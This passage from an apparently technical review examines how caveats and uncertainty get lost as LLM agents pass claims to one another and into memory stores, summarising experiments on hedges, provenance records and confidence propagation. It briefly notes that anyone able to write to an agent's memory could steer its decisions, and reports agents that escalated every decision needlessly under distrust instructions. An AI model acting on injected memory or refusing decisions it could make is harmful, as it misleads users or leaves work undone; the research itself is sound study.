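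An agent can also recheck the evidence much more easily. NASA needed military equipment to photograph the wing, and few of the dossier's readers could have seen a secret intelligence report, but an agent can often reopen a document using some extra tokens. A short summary is therefore less risky when the source remains available and the system has a rule for deciding when to consult it.

Shared biases may be a bigger problem for agents than for people. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of overlooking a flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

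$$0.3^5\approx0.0024$$

or about one in 400. If all five are copies of one model that reliably overlooks the same kind of flaw, the chance is still 30%. Real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since random sampling and different instructions introduce some variety. People can share biases too, as the Iraq analysts did, but an organization can at least recruit people with different training and experience.

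Agents may also be worse at judging the sender. A manager who has worked with a colleague for ten years knows whether she tends to exaggerate, but an orchestrator with no memory of earlier tasks has no basis for judging a subagent this way unless its designers supply a record of the subagent's past errors. Long experience doesn't always help, though, since trust in a familiar expert helped mislead the Columbia managers.

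Papers that apply March and Simon's concept directly to agent systems are hard to find. The closest idea is confidence laundering, in which later agents trust a fragile judgment because it looks settled. Other research deals with parts of the problem:

- *SAUP* (2024) presents a method for estimating an agent's uncertainty over all the steps of a task, because a measurement at the last step alone misses what has built up earlier. This concerns the agent's own uncertainty, so a low score would not show that the agent had kept the caveats in its sources.
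- *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) calls for uncertainty management that people can trace across a whole system of agents. Tracing would help an investigator find the step at which a qualification disappeared, much as the briefing records did for Columbia.
- *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) warns that specialized agents may interpret the same information differently because they lack a shared understanding of what it means. March and Simon's remark about poor vocabulary suggests a further risk, that an agent with no standard way to express a doubt will settle it before reporting.

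March and Simon's basic argument applies well to language models because it does not depend on human psychology. A receiver that gets only a conclusion cannot check it, so designers should pay most attention to the first agent that turns a source into a conclusion. The need for common assumptions applies too. If several agents must work from the same estimate, somebody has to choose one, and the choice is safer if the estimate comes with a note explaining its basis.

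Remedies that protect people from retaliation are less useful for agents, which do not need anonymity to disagree. Independent review still makes sense, but a reviewer that runs on the same model and reads the same summary as the orchestrator is not independent, because it has no more evidence and may share the orchestrator's blind spots.

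## How a later agent comes to act on a tentative claim as fact

A missing caveat does little harm until somebody relies on the claim, which can happen within seconds among agents. For example, one agent writes that drug X reduces relapse and another adds the drug to a draft treatment plan, without either of them opening the preprint behind the claim.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* uses the term **uncertain decision handoff** for cases where an agent settles on a search query, a tool call or an answer while still uncertain, and another component then uses the result. This can lead to **confidence laundering**, in which the next component relies on the result too much because it looks finished. The effect resembles uncertainty absorption in organizations, but here a rigid format can cause it. A tool call has fields for the tool's name and inputs, but usually has no field for how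 uncertain the agent was.

One of the paper's examples is the question of where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. An agent that finds pages about both might pass on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A later agent would then have no sign that the question was ambiguous.

### A near-tie and a confident choice

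The paper's main argument is that very different states of mind can lead to the same message. Suppose two agents each choose among three search queries, and each sends the one it thinks is best.

| Query | Confident agent | Undecided agent |
|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 95% | 36% |
| $q_2$ | 3% | 34% |
| $q_3$ | 2% | 30% |
| Query sent | $q_1$ | $q_1$ |

Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the two sets of probabilities, and let $\Phi$ be the rule that picks the most probable query. Then

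$$\pi_1\neq\pi_2\quad\text{but}\quad\Phi(\pi_1)=\Phi(\pi_2)=q_1$$

The rule is many-to-one, so it has no inverse. Any method $g$ the receiver uses to estimate the risk from the query alone must give the same answer in both cases, because $\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2)$. The receiver cannot tell from the query that the undecided agent's uncertainty was about 1.58 bits, close to the maximum for three options, or that the confident agent's was 0.33 bits.

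In practice, a receiver often has more information than the output alone. For example, it can run $q_1$ and notice that the results are poor. This is new evidence about the query, but it doesn't show that the sender almost chose $q_2$.

The researchers tested how much doubt a receiver could detect from an answer alone. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, use web search to answer questions that require facts from several sources. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and labelled the model uncertain if the answers were spread over many groups. They then used a second component to predict this label from a single final answer. Its AUROC was 0.618, which means that given one uncertain case and one settled case, it would rank them correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

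The difficulty of a question was no substitute for a measure of the first model's uncertainty. The model was highly uncertain about 78% of the easy questions, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones. Predictions improved when the second component also received some signal of the first model's uncertainty.

In another comparison, the researchers measured overconfidence in several models that received upstream outputs with or without such a signal. Every model was less overconfident with the signal. We would expect this if the argument is right, but it would also happen if the signal made models doubt everything. A stronger test would also measure how many good outputs the models rejected.

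Sending probabilities instead of a choice helps only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), models working together to solve mazes did better when they exchanged well-calibrated probabilities than when they exchanged only actions, but the advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased.

Omitting doubts may also affect whether a system completes its task. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents send their orchestrator three things: a summary of their progress, uncertainty and obstacles; a request for changes; and supporting evidence. Removing any one of these lowered the success rate on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Because the summary combines uncertainty with other information, the experiment can't isolate the effect of omitting uncertainty.

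### Why the last agent's confidence is a poor guide

*Lost in Communication* (2026) tests whether developers can catch weak claims by measuring the confidence of an orchestrator that relays a subagent's reply as the final answer. It applies four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models. The tasks involve recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools.

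The two agents' uncertainty was only weakly correlated even when the relayed content was fixed, so changes to the message can't fully explain the weak correlation. The paper calls the weakening of the signal between them **vanishing uncertainty**.

Suppose a developer asks a subagent 20 times when a bridge opened, and it answers "1931" 11 times and gives other years nine times. In the actual run, it sends "1931" to the orchestrator. With that year in its context window, the orchestrator writes "1931" in all 20 replies the developer samples. An uncertainty estimate based on how much those replies vary would be zero, and one based on the probability of each token would probably be very low.

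Both estimators work correctly in this example, but they answer a different question from the developer's. They measure how sure the orchestrator is about what to write, given the message. Suppose that the orchestrator copies the year correctly 99% of the time and the subagent is right 55% of the time. Ignoring the small chance that a copying error produces the right year, the final answer is correct with probability

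$$0.99\times0.55\approx0.54$$

An estimator that looks only at the orchestrator would give a figure close to 99%.

The orchestrator could still become less confident in "1931" if it has learned from other texts that the bridge opened in 1937. It may also detect a disagreement if several subagents send it conflicting reports. Relaying one reply is a simple case, and results from two agents don't show how much uncertainty is lost in a larger system.

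One response is to calculate uncertainty over the whole network of messages. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) treats each output as a point in a graph, with arrows from the earlier outputs that the agent used to produce it. The uncertainty of an output then depends partly on the uncertainty of those earlier ones. In the bridge example, the subagent's 55% would affect the uncertainty calculated for the orchestrator's answer.

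### A remark that went out of date

An agent can also pass information to a later version of itself through a memory product. Kwon, whose test sentences about Alice's clearance showed that a hedge barely changes an embedding, also studied what agents do with the stored facts.

The most ordinary case involves no false statement and no attacker. In a constructed conversation, someone mentions that Alice is an administrator. After the discussion moves on to other subjects, Alice loses that role and becomes a "viewer", the lowest level of access. An agent then has to use only the stored memory to decide whether to grant her requests.

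Kwon tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, on four conversations and made four requests after each. When the conversation included Alice's change of role, both products updated the memory, and the agent granted no unauthorized access. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept her old role, and the agent gave her unauthorized access on 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

The products had no way to detect a change that nobody reported, but a careful record would have made it easier to ask whether the information was still current. LangMem stored the promotion as having happened "last week", which becomes misleading once the week is over. The mem0 example did include an approximate date, but the agent apparently didn't use it to judge the memory's age.

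In a case from March 2026, Amazon said that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied that AI was the cause and said that its systems had let a user error spread too far. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon was responding to press coverage that linked its outages more broadly to AI-assisted changes. Neither account mentions whether the tool warned about the age of its source, so we can't tell whether a caveat was lost.

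### How often memory products remove caveats

In a further test, Kwon entered casual remarks about Alice's promotion into three memory systems: mem0, LangMem and a store that keeps every remark verbatim. Mem0 and LangMem turned the remarks into standalone facts in all ten trials, while the verbatim store never did.

This result is less general than it sounds. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but most of those listed only mention the promotion in passing, and the test counted lost attributions rather than lost hedges. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use hedged remarks. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into an unhedged fact in 12 attempts, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of 12. It also removed the attribution from all 12 attributed claims, although it kept the original remarks alongside the new facts.

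In a much larger test, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (*When Memory Becomes Authority*, 2026) combined seven ways of writing memories, most adapted from existing products, with seven models, and gave each combination 350 conversations. Each conversation contained a claim that the agent should not act on without the user's approval. For example, a third party might report that the user lives in Seattle. If the memory reads "The user lives in Seattle", a later agent could update the user's profile as though the user had provided the information.

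Memories lost such limits in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the claims. On average, this happened in 17.8% of conversations, a fairly low figure mainly because the models stored only 26% of the claims. About two-thirds of the stored claims (17.8 out of 26) had lost their limits.

When Zhan and colleagues required the models to store the claim, 55.8% of all conversations produced a memory without the proper caveats. This fell to 9.9% when they also asked the models to record who made the claim, how uncertain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. The models still stored the claims about as often.

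How often memories lose caveats also depends on the kind of source. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites another study by the researcher who tested mem0 and LangMem. In that study, 55% of memories based on hearsay in conversations lost the information about how well-founded the claim was, compared with 7% of those based on business e-mail.

### Confident wording and its source

To find out which caveats affect a decision, Kwon put different versions of the same false claim directly into the agent's prompt. Alice was a viewer, but every version presented her as an administrator. The table shows how often the agent gave her unauthorized access over 72 requests.

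| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Same claim, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Same claim, attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
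| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% recurs because of the mix of requests, since the models that reached it granted everything an administrator could do. The important comparison is how far the other figures fall below it. Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only for Claude Haiku, while the word "probably" at least halved the rate for every model.

When Kwon made Alice a real administrator but gave three models a confident memory that she was only a viewer, all three refused every legitimate request, which shows that the agents did not simply prefer to say yes.

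Some hedges had little effect. "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to as many unauthorized grants as the plain statement in four of the five models. The models' explanations suggest two reasons. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the hedge as a reason for doubt in their explanations of the 19 grants that Kwon examined. One explanation repeated the word "reportedly" but still described Alice's clearance as sufficient. In 18 of its 19 grants, Claude Sonnet acknowledged that the information was unverified but granted access anyway. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

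A newer model, GPT-5.4, did much better, making unauthorized grants on only 5% of requests with hearsay wording such as "reportedly" or "rumor has it". The weakness may therefore shrink as models improve, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still made unauthorized grants on 41% of these requests.

Kwon, the paper's only author, used artificial scenarios throughout and ran most tests at temperature zero, with almost no randomness in the answers. The percentages therefore describe these particular requests and don't measure how often a deployed agent would make such mistakes. The difference in results between plain and hedged wording remained when Kwon repeated the test with three models at a temperature of 0.7. It also appeared in a second task, approving expenses, but the hedges had less effect there.

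The results also suggest a security risk. If agents act on confidently worded claims without checking the source, anyone who can add to an agent's memory may be able to influence its decisions. Preserving hedges offers little protection, because a dishonest person can leave them out.

### Labels and distrust instructions

A developer could warn the agent about its memory. Kwon tested a passive label, which described the information as never verified, and an active instruction, which told the agent not to trust the information and to refer any decision that depended on it to somebody else.

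The table shows the results for the access agent. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the memory was correct, so the agent didn't need to escalate.

| Model | Wrong grants, no warning | Wrong grants, label | Wrong grants, instruction | Needless escalations, label | Needless escalations, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
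| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The label helped the two Claude models, but it also made them escalate many decisions that they could have made correctly. GPT-4o mini made as many wrong grants as before and also escalated some decisions needlessly. The instruction prevented every wrong grant because the agents stopped deciding altogether. Every decision in this test depended on the memory, so the agents were doing what the instruction told them to do, but applying such a warning to all memories makes them practically useless.

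The label's failure with Qwen is puzzling, because "recorded but never verified" had reduced the same model's unauthorized grants to zero in the earlier test. Kwon argues that a doubt works better as part of the claim than as a note beside a confident statement. This fits the results for "probably", but the two are hard to tell apart when both versions describe the record as unverified. Small differences in wording may matter more than Kwon suggests.

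Changing the memory itself worked better. When Kwon instructed the memory-writing model to preserve hedges, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The model still recorded confident statements as confident, and the agent still acted on them correctly.

Labels may also work better when they correspond to specific permissions. Zhan and colleagues labelled each memory by whether it could authorize an action. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. However, they chose the model for this test partly because it responded well to such labels, so other models might do worse.

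### A second source

The most reliable remedy in Kwon's tests was a second source. The agent could look up Alice's clearance in an official directory and was told to check the memory against it. Three models each handled 30 requests, escalating none and granting none wrongly, whether the memory was false or correct. Results were also good when the memory carried no warning, so the directory accounts for most of the success.

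The directory was always right and stated Alice's clearance directly. Real sources are often less accurate or less direct. They can be out of date, or they can repeat the original mistake, as many of the papers in Greenberg's citation network did.

Receivers can also follow a bad message even when they have good evidence. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the evidence they needed for question answering and database tasks, then compared the models' answers with and without a message from another agent.

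The models could answer 2,667 items correctly without the message. With it, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1%. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 errors examined, the model had copied the wrong answer given in the message. Answering before seeing the message did not protect the models from its errors.

These results limit what we can conclude from the directory's success, though they don't contradict it. An agent can easily compare "admin" with "viewer", but it has to do some reasoning when the evidence is spread over several passages. It may then accept a wrong answer that is already written out rather than work out the right one. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that a second source will help most when it answers the same question directly.

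### Caveats that never arrive and caveats that receivers ignore

An agent may act on a tentative claim because it never saw the caveat, or because it saw the caveat and ignored it. The outcome looks the same, but the remedies differ. If the caveat never arrived, developers have to change what the sender writes or what the memory keeps. If the receiver ignored it, they need to change how the receiver makes decisions, because a more faithful message won't help.

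A developer can test whether the caveat was lost on the way or the receiving agent failed to act on it by restoring the caveat by hand and running the final step again. If the decision changes, the caveat had probably been lost. If the decision stays the same, the receiving agent is at least part of the problem.

Kwon's verbatim store comes close to such a test. It kept the original remark about Alice's promotion and showed that it came from a user. With this version, Claude Sonnet made no unauthorized grants, so the rewriting had caused that model's failure. The other four models made them on 72% of requests, just as they had with the rewritten memory. Adding an "unverified" label lowered the rate to 6% or less for three of those four, but Qwen stayed at 72%, so a better memory would not have been enough for that model.

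Gong and colleagues provide further evidence that receiving models can ignore warnings. They relabelled the upstream message as "unverified tool output" in two of the question-answering tasks and found no significant change in how often the message overrode correct answers, though the sample for one task was too small to rule out a modest effect. Telling the model to prioritise its own evidence didn't help either.

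The receiver's answers improved more when the researchers told it where the error in the message was than when they gave it a general warning. Pointing it to the wrong place did not improve its answers. A developer seldom knows where the error is, but the result suggests that "one unreplicated preprint, 40 patients" could be more useful to a receiver than "unverified", because it identifies what is weak about the claim.

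Withholding doubtful messages is another option, but it can lower accuracy. Gong and colleagues found that removing an incorrect message improved accuracy, while removing a correct one lowered it by 21 to 25 percentage points. To avoid lowering accuracy overall, about 66% of the messages a filter blocked would have to be incorrect on a database task, and 94% on one of the question-answering tasks.

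A system can have both problems, and correcting only one may not be enough. Suppose that 30% of caveats reach the receiver and it takes 40% of those into account. Only 12% of all caveats then affect a decision. If developers make sure that every caveat arrives, the figure rises to 40%, but the receiver still ignores most of them.

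## Sending confidence and evidence status along with the claim

An agent that passes on a claim can also pass on information about how far to rely on it. In the drug example, the subagent that read the preprint could tell the orchestrator about the 40 patients and the lack of replication. It has four main ways to send such information:

- **A hedge in prose** is part of the sentence, as in "Drug X may reduce relapse."
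- **A numerical confidence** stands beside the sentence, as in "Drug X reduces relapse (confidence 0.6)."
- **A structured record** has separate fields for the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of its transmission.
- **A latent signal** is a set of numbers from the model's internal activations, which the next model receives along with the text.

| Carrier | What it preserves | Who can read it | How it fails |
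|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge in prose | A rough degree of certainty | People and any language model | A later agent drops it, or two readers interpret it differently |
| Numerical confidence | A more exact degree of certainty | People, models and ordinary software | It gives no reason for the doubt, and the number may be wrong |
| Structured record | The source, the evidence and how well it supports the claim | People, models and ordinary software | An agent miscopies a field, ignores it, or changes the claim beside it |
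| Latent signal | Possibly, doubts that the model did not put into words | Only a model or classifier trained to use it | People can't inspect it, and it may not work between different models |

A program can use a confidence score to send every claim below 0.8 for review, but the score doesn't show the reviewer whether to look for a larger study or reread the preprint. An evidence record can show this, though it takes more space and somebody has to fill it in correctly. A hedge carries the least information, but it stays with the claim when someone quotes only that sentence.

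A number can also be ambiguous. A subagent may be 99% sure that the preprint reports fewer relapses but have little reason to believe the drug works. If it sends only "0.99", the orchestrator can't tell whether that refers to what the preprint reports or to whether the drug works. The message therefore needs separate fields for confidence that the source was read correctly and for the strength of the source's evidence.

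### Five agents with and without a record

Cao and Dou tested structured records in chains of five agents. They used only claims labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims checked against Wikipedia. The available evidence neither supports nor contradicts these claims. The agents received no new evidence, so they had no good reason to make a claim firmer or more detailed.

The researchers used five small open models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. In same-model chains, one model did all five rewrites, and the results below combine these chains across all five models. In the mixed chain, each model did one rewrite, in the order listed. Every claim went through each chain three times with different random seeds.

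Every agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent. In the text-only condition, an agent received the previous agent's text and returned plain text. In the other condition, it received a structured record and returned the same fields as JSON.

The table shows the percentage of outputs that still had substantially the same meaning as the original claim.

| Chain | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
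|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, text only | 74.73 | 68.91 | 65.84 | 63.99 | 62.67 |
| Same model, with record | 98.07 | 97.25 | 97.13 | 96.97 | 96.95 |
| Mixed, text only | 93.53 | 90.33 | 79.27 | 41.60 | 31.33 |
| Mixed, with record | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 95.80 | 95.73 |

Without the record, about two-thirds of the damage in the same-model chains occurred in the first rewrite. The mixed chain started better but ended much worse. By its last stage, 28.93% of outputs had added information to the claim, 20.67% contradicted it, 12.33% had lost it and 6.73% kept only part of it. On average, neither the original claim nor the evidence supported 59% of the factual content in these outputs, compared with 31% in the same-model chains. With the record, the figure was under 3% in both kinds of chain.

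The fixed order of the models makes it hard to judge whether mixing them is harmful. The largest fall came at Mistral's stage, and the cause could be Mistral itself, its position or the changes that earlier models had made. Qwen, which came first, preserved 93.53% of the claims. If it did equally well at the start of its own chain, the other four models must have averaged only about 70% on their first rewrites. A model may change little more when it rewrites its own output, while each new model in a mixed chain makes its own first round of changes. That would produce a steep fall even if the models did not interfere with each other.

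The records survived less well than the claims. In same-model chains, between 84% and 94% of outputs at each stage had a complete record. In the mixed chain, the figure was at least 99.67% at four stages but only 64.60% at Mistral's. It was 99.93% at the next stage, but this doesn't mean that Granite recovered what Mistral had lost, because the measure covers one stage at a time. The stage-by-stage failure rates imply that between 64.2% and 64.6% of mixed chains had a complete record throughout. For same-model chains, the possible range is 52% to 84%.

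### What else could explain the improvement

The word "verified" in the prompt was misleading because the agents had nothing to verify the claims with. An agent with only the text might respond by adding facts from its training or correcting the claim. At the first stage of the text-only, same-model chains, a tenth of outputs added information and another tenth contradicted the claim, which is consistent with this. An agent with the record could see that the evidence was insufficient, so it had less reason to do either. Part of the record's benefit may therefore have come from counteracting the prompt, and that benefit could shrink with a neutral one.

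The format may also have encouraged copying, since the easiest way to fill the claim field in the JSON output is to repeat the claim from the input. In the first three stages of the mixed chain, the embedding distance from the original was 0.000. Even a paraphrase that keeps the meaning usually changes an embedding slightly, so these agents were probably repeating the claim word for word. Copying is a sensible way to pass on a single sentence, but the instruction "copy this claim" might have worked just as well without any provenance.

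Cao and Dou call for tests of the framework's separate components. One such test could use a neutral prompt and four kinds of message:

- the claim alone, in plain text
- the claim alone, in JSON
- the claim and its provenance, in plain text
- the claim and its provenance, in JSON

If the claim alone were preserved as well in JSON as the full record was, the format would explain the result. The provenance information would explain part of the result if it also helped in plain text.

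Even then, the experiment would cover only part of what agents do. Each claim was already short, whereas a subagent with a 60-page trial report must first decide what to claim. The researchers also gave the first agent the correct support status. In a working system, a model would often have to assign it, and later agents would preserve a wrong status as carefully as a right one. No agent had to act on the claims either, and Kwon's access tests showed that a receiver can ignore a label it has read.

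To guard against losses like those at Mistral's stage, software could store the source, status and history under an identifier, so that agents would only have to pass on the claim and the identifier. An agent could still attach the wrong identifier or change the claim, but it could no longer drop half the record while reformatting it.

### Adding up the risk over several steps

Even if every agent reports an accurate confidence, the receiver has to combine the reports. *PropUQ-MAS* gives a rule for this. Let $u_v$ be the chance that an agent makes an error of its own when it writes output $v$, and let $r_v$ be the total chance that $v$ is wrong, including errors from earlier outputs. Then

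$$r_v = 1-(1-u_v)\prod_{p}(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p)$$

where the product runs over the earlier outputs $p$ that the agent used. The factor $\alpha_{pv}$ is the chance that the agent accepts $p$ if $p$ is wrong. The output is correct only if the agent makes no error of its own and accepts no error from anyone else.

Take a chain of three agents, each with a 10% chance of making its own error, and suppose that each accepts whatever it receives. The first output has a 10% chance of being wrong. For the next two,

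$$r_2=1-0.9\times0.9=0.19$$

$$r_3=1-0.9\times0.81=0.271$$

The last answer therefore has a 27.1% chance of being wrong. If each agent caught half of the errors it received ($\alpha = 0.5$), the final risk would fall to about 16.5%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. The total risk would be 10% if all three agents erred on exactly the same cases, and 30% if no two erred on the same case. The assumption can also fail in a more troublesome way, when a misleading message makes the receiver both accept an error and reason badly about everything else.

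One of the paper's examples concerns four painters who work 3/8 of a day, every day, for three weeks. The question is how many hours each of them works, and the correct answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, while a third answered 189. The agent that combined their answers chose 47.25 and put its own uncertainty at 10%. It had accepted the two wrong answers with a weight of 0.9 and the right one with a weight of 0.3. Given the agents' uncertainties of 20%, 30% and 5%, the rule puts the final risk at

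$$1-0.9\,(1-0.18)(1-0.27)(1-0.015)\approx0.469$$

This is still below 50% for an answer that was wrong, but it is a much better warning than 10%.

The rule also helped in most of the paper's larger tests. In chains of four Qwen3 8B agents that answered medical questions, the AUROC for detecting wrong final answers rose from 0.600 to 0.791. The agents' self-reported acceptance weights contributed little. Setting them all to 1 lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044 in the nine comparisons, so most of the benefit came from including the earlier agents' uncertainty at all.

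### Two reports from one source

Confidence is harder to combine when several agents report the same thing. Suppose an orchestrator starts with even odds that drug X works, and a positive preprint is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. After one report of the preprint, the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Suppose two subagents read the same preprint and each reports that drug X reduces relapse. If the orchestrator treats the reports as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by three twice and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. The second multiplication is unjustified because both reports come from the same study of 40 patients.

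The PropUQ-MAS rule errs in the opposite direction on the same two reports, because it treats each input as a separate way for an error to enter. If each report has a 25% chance of being wrong and the orchestrator accepts both without adding errors of its own, the rule gives an error probability of $1-0.75\times0.75\approx0.44$.

| How the orchestrator counts the two reports | Chance that the claim is wrong |
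|---|---|
| As one piece of evidence | 25% |
| As two independent confirmations | 10% |
| As two independent routes for error | 44% |

If the reports came from two separate studies of equal strength, 10% would be right, but the rule would still give 44%. The rule suits steps that build on each other, such as a calculation that uses an earlier result. It works poorly for weighing separate reports of the same fact, because each additional report raises the estimated risk.

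The orchestrator needs the source of each report to choose the right row of the table. If records name their sources, it can recognize that two reports rely on the same preprint and group them before combining reports. Two confidence values of 0.75 don't show whether the reports share a source.

Matching source names catches only the simplest cases. One subagent might cite the preprint while another cites a news story about it. Similarly, the grant application in Greenberg's study cited two papers that rested on one untested idea. The orchestrator could detect the shared origin only if the history field traced each claim back to the original study.

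If two subagents independently extract the same figure from a table in one study, it is less likely that either misread the table. Their agreement doesn't strengthen the study's evidence, though, and copies of one model may misread a table in the same way.

### Whether hedges match a model's confidence

Sending a confidence level along with a claim is useful only if it reflects the model's internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether uncertainty markers do so across 13 models and 11 datasets. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence.

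Models don't necessarily use "likely" the way people do, so the researchers tested whether each model at least used such expressions consistently. For each expression, they calculated the model's average confidence when using it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, when the average came from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when it came from a different one. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. An orchestrator that learned what a subagent means by "likely" on one task could therefore badly misjudge the subagent's confidence on the next.

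Most models seemed to rank expressions in a similar order on different datasets, but much of this agreement came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Readers could therefore rely fairly well on whether a sentence was hedged, but often not on the difference between "possibly" and "probably". Larger models used expressions more consistently, but the confidence levels behind their different expressions were even closer together.

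These results concern a model's doubts about its own answers, with at most one hedge per sentence, not how well it relays a source's hedges.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

Training can bring a model's wording closer to its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how consistent the answers were. They then added a hedge to each answer to match its consistency, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% and "likely" for 55% to 70%, and trained the model on the results.

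The match between wording and confidence was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three open models started at 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59, while training with hedges worked into the sentence raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. The share of correct answers fell by less than four percentage points in the one model checked for this. A version trained to predict a number did slightly better than the versions that used words (0.81 compared with 0.78 on one dataset), so words were almost as easy to learn as numbers.

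Some of the resulting sentences could mislead another agent. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley was the model's best guess, but another agent could easily read the sentence as evidence against him. On the dataset containing this question, more than half of the model's answers were at the "impossible" or "almost impossible" level. A message such as "best guess: Bryan Elsley, low confidence" would convey the same doubt with less risk of confusion.

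In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The model received a reward when the score matched how consistent its sampled answers were. It also predicted how well its scores would match. Among answers that did better than average, those with more accurate predictions influenced training more.

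On a similar scale, averaged over ten datasets, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the extra weight for accurate predictions, the scores were 0.77 and 0.51, so ordinary training did not help Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to make their hedging more faithful. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, although both are now older models.

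The last step of this method is itself a handoff, because a second model turned the scores into hedges. The match was only slightly weaker, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The second model had a list of suitable hedges for each score, which may be why it did much better than models that choose their own wording. Two agents that exchanged hedges would need to share such a list, because the same word can cover different ranges. In American intelligence reports, for instance, "likely" extends to 80%, not 70%.

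Both methods use consistency as the standard. Eikema and colleagues point out that a model giving the same wrong answer every time will therefore learn to state it confidently.

### Acting on a measured confidence

An orchestrator can estimate a subagent's uncertainty by sampling its answer several times, instead of relying on the confidence the subagent reports. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes an orchestrator that takes four extra samples of each worker's answer, then calculates how much the answers disagree in meaning and how closely their embeddings cluster. If either value is outside a set limit, the orchestrator usually asks again, tries another worker or consults several at once.

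| Benchmark | What it tests | Correct or safe without the measures | Correct or safe with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
| JailbreakBench | Refusing disguised harmful requests | 25% | 61% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps | 70% | 78% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue | Combining facts from several sources | 55% | 45% |
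| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several sources | 68% | 54% |

The measures helped when workers gave vague or conflicting answers, but hurt when the main difficulty was finding the right facts. Asking again does not supply a missing fact, and it probably gives the system another chance to abandon a correct answer. The measures also missed errors that a worker repeated consistently. For example, one StrategyQA question asks whether Jon Brower Minnoch, the heaviest person on record, had anorexia nervosa. A worker that mistook him for someone else in every sample would appear perfectly confident.

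### Signals from inside the model

Those mixed results illustrate the argument in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a receiver can't decide what to do from a single number. An agent might be 60% confident because the question is ambiguous, its search found too little or its sources disagree. The best response is to ask the user in the first case, search again in the second and compare the sources in the third. A written explanation can distinguish these cases, but it includes only what the agent mentions, and its effect can depend on the phrasing.

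The paper therefore proposes to send a signal taken from the activations that the model computes before it settles on an output. It describes three versions:

- A small classifier reads the activations and produces a risk score, which is easy to use but is again a single number.
- The system converts the activations into a few vectors and adds them to the next model's input beside the ordinary text.
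- The next model receives part of the first model's internal state directly.

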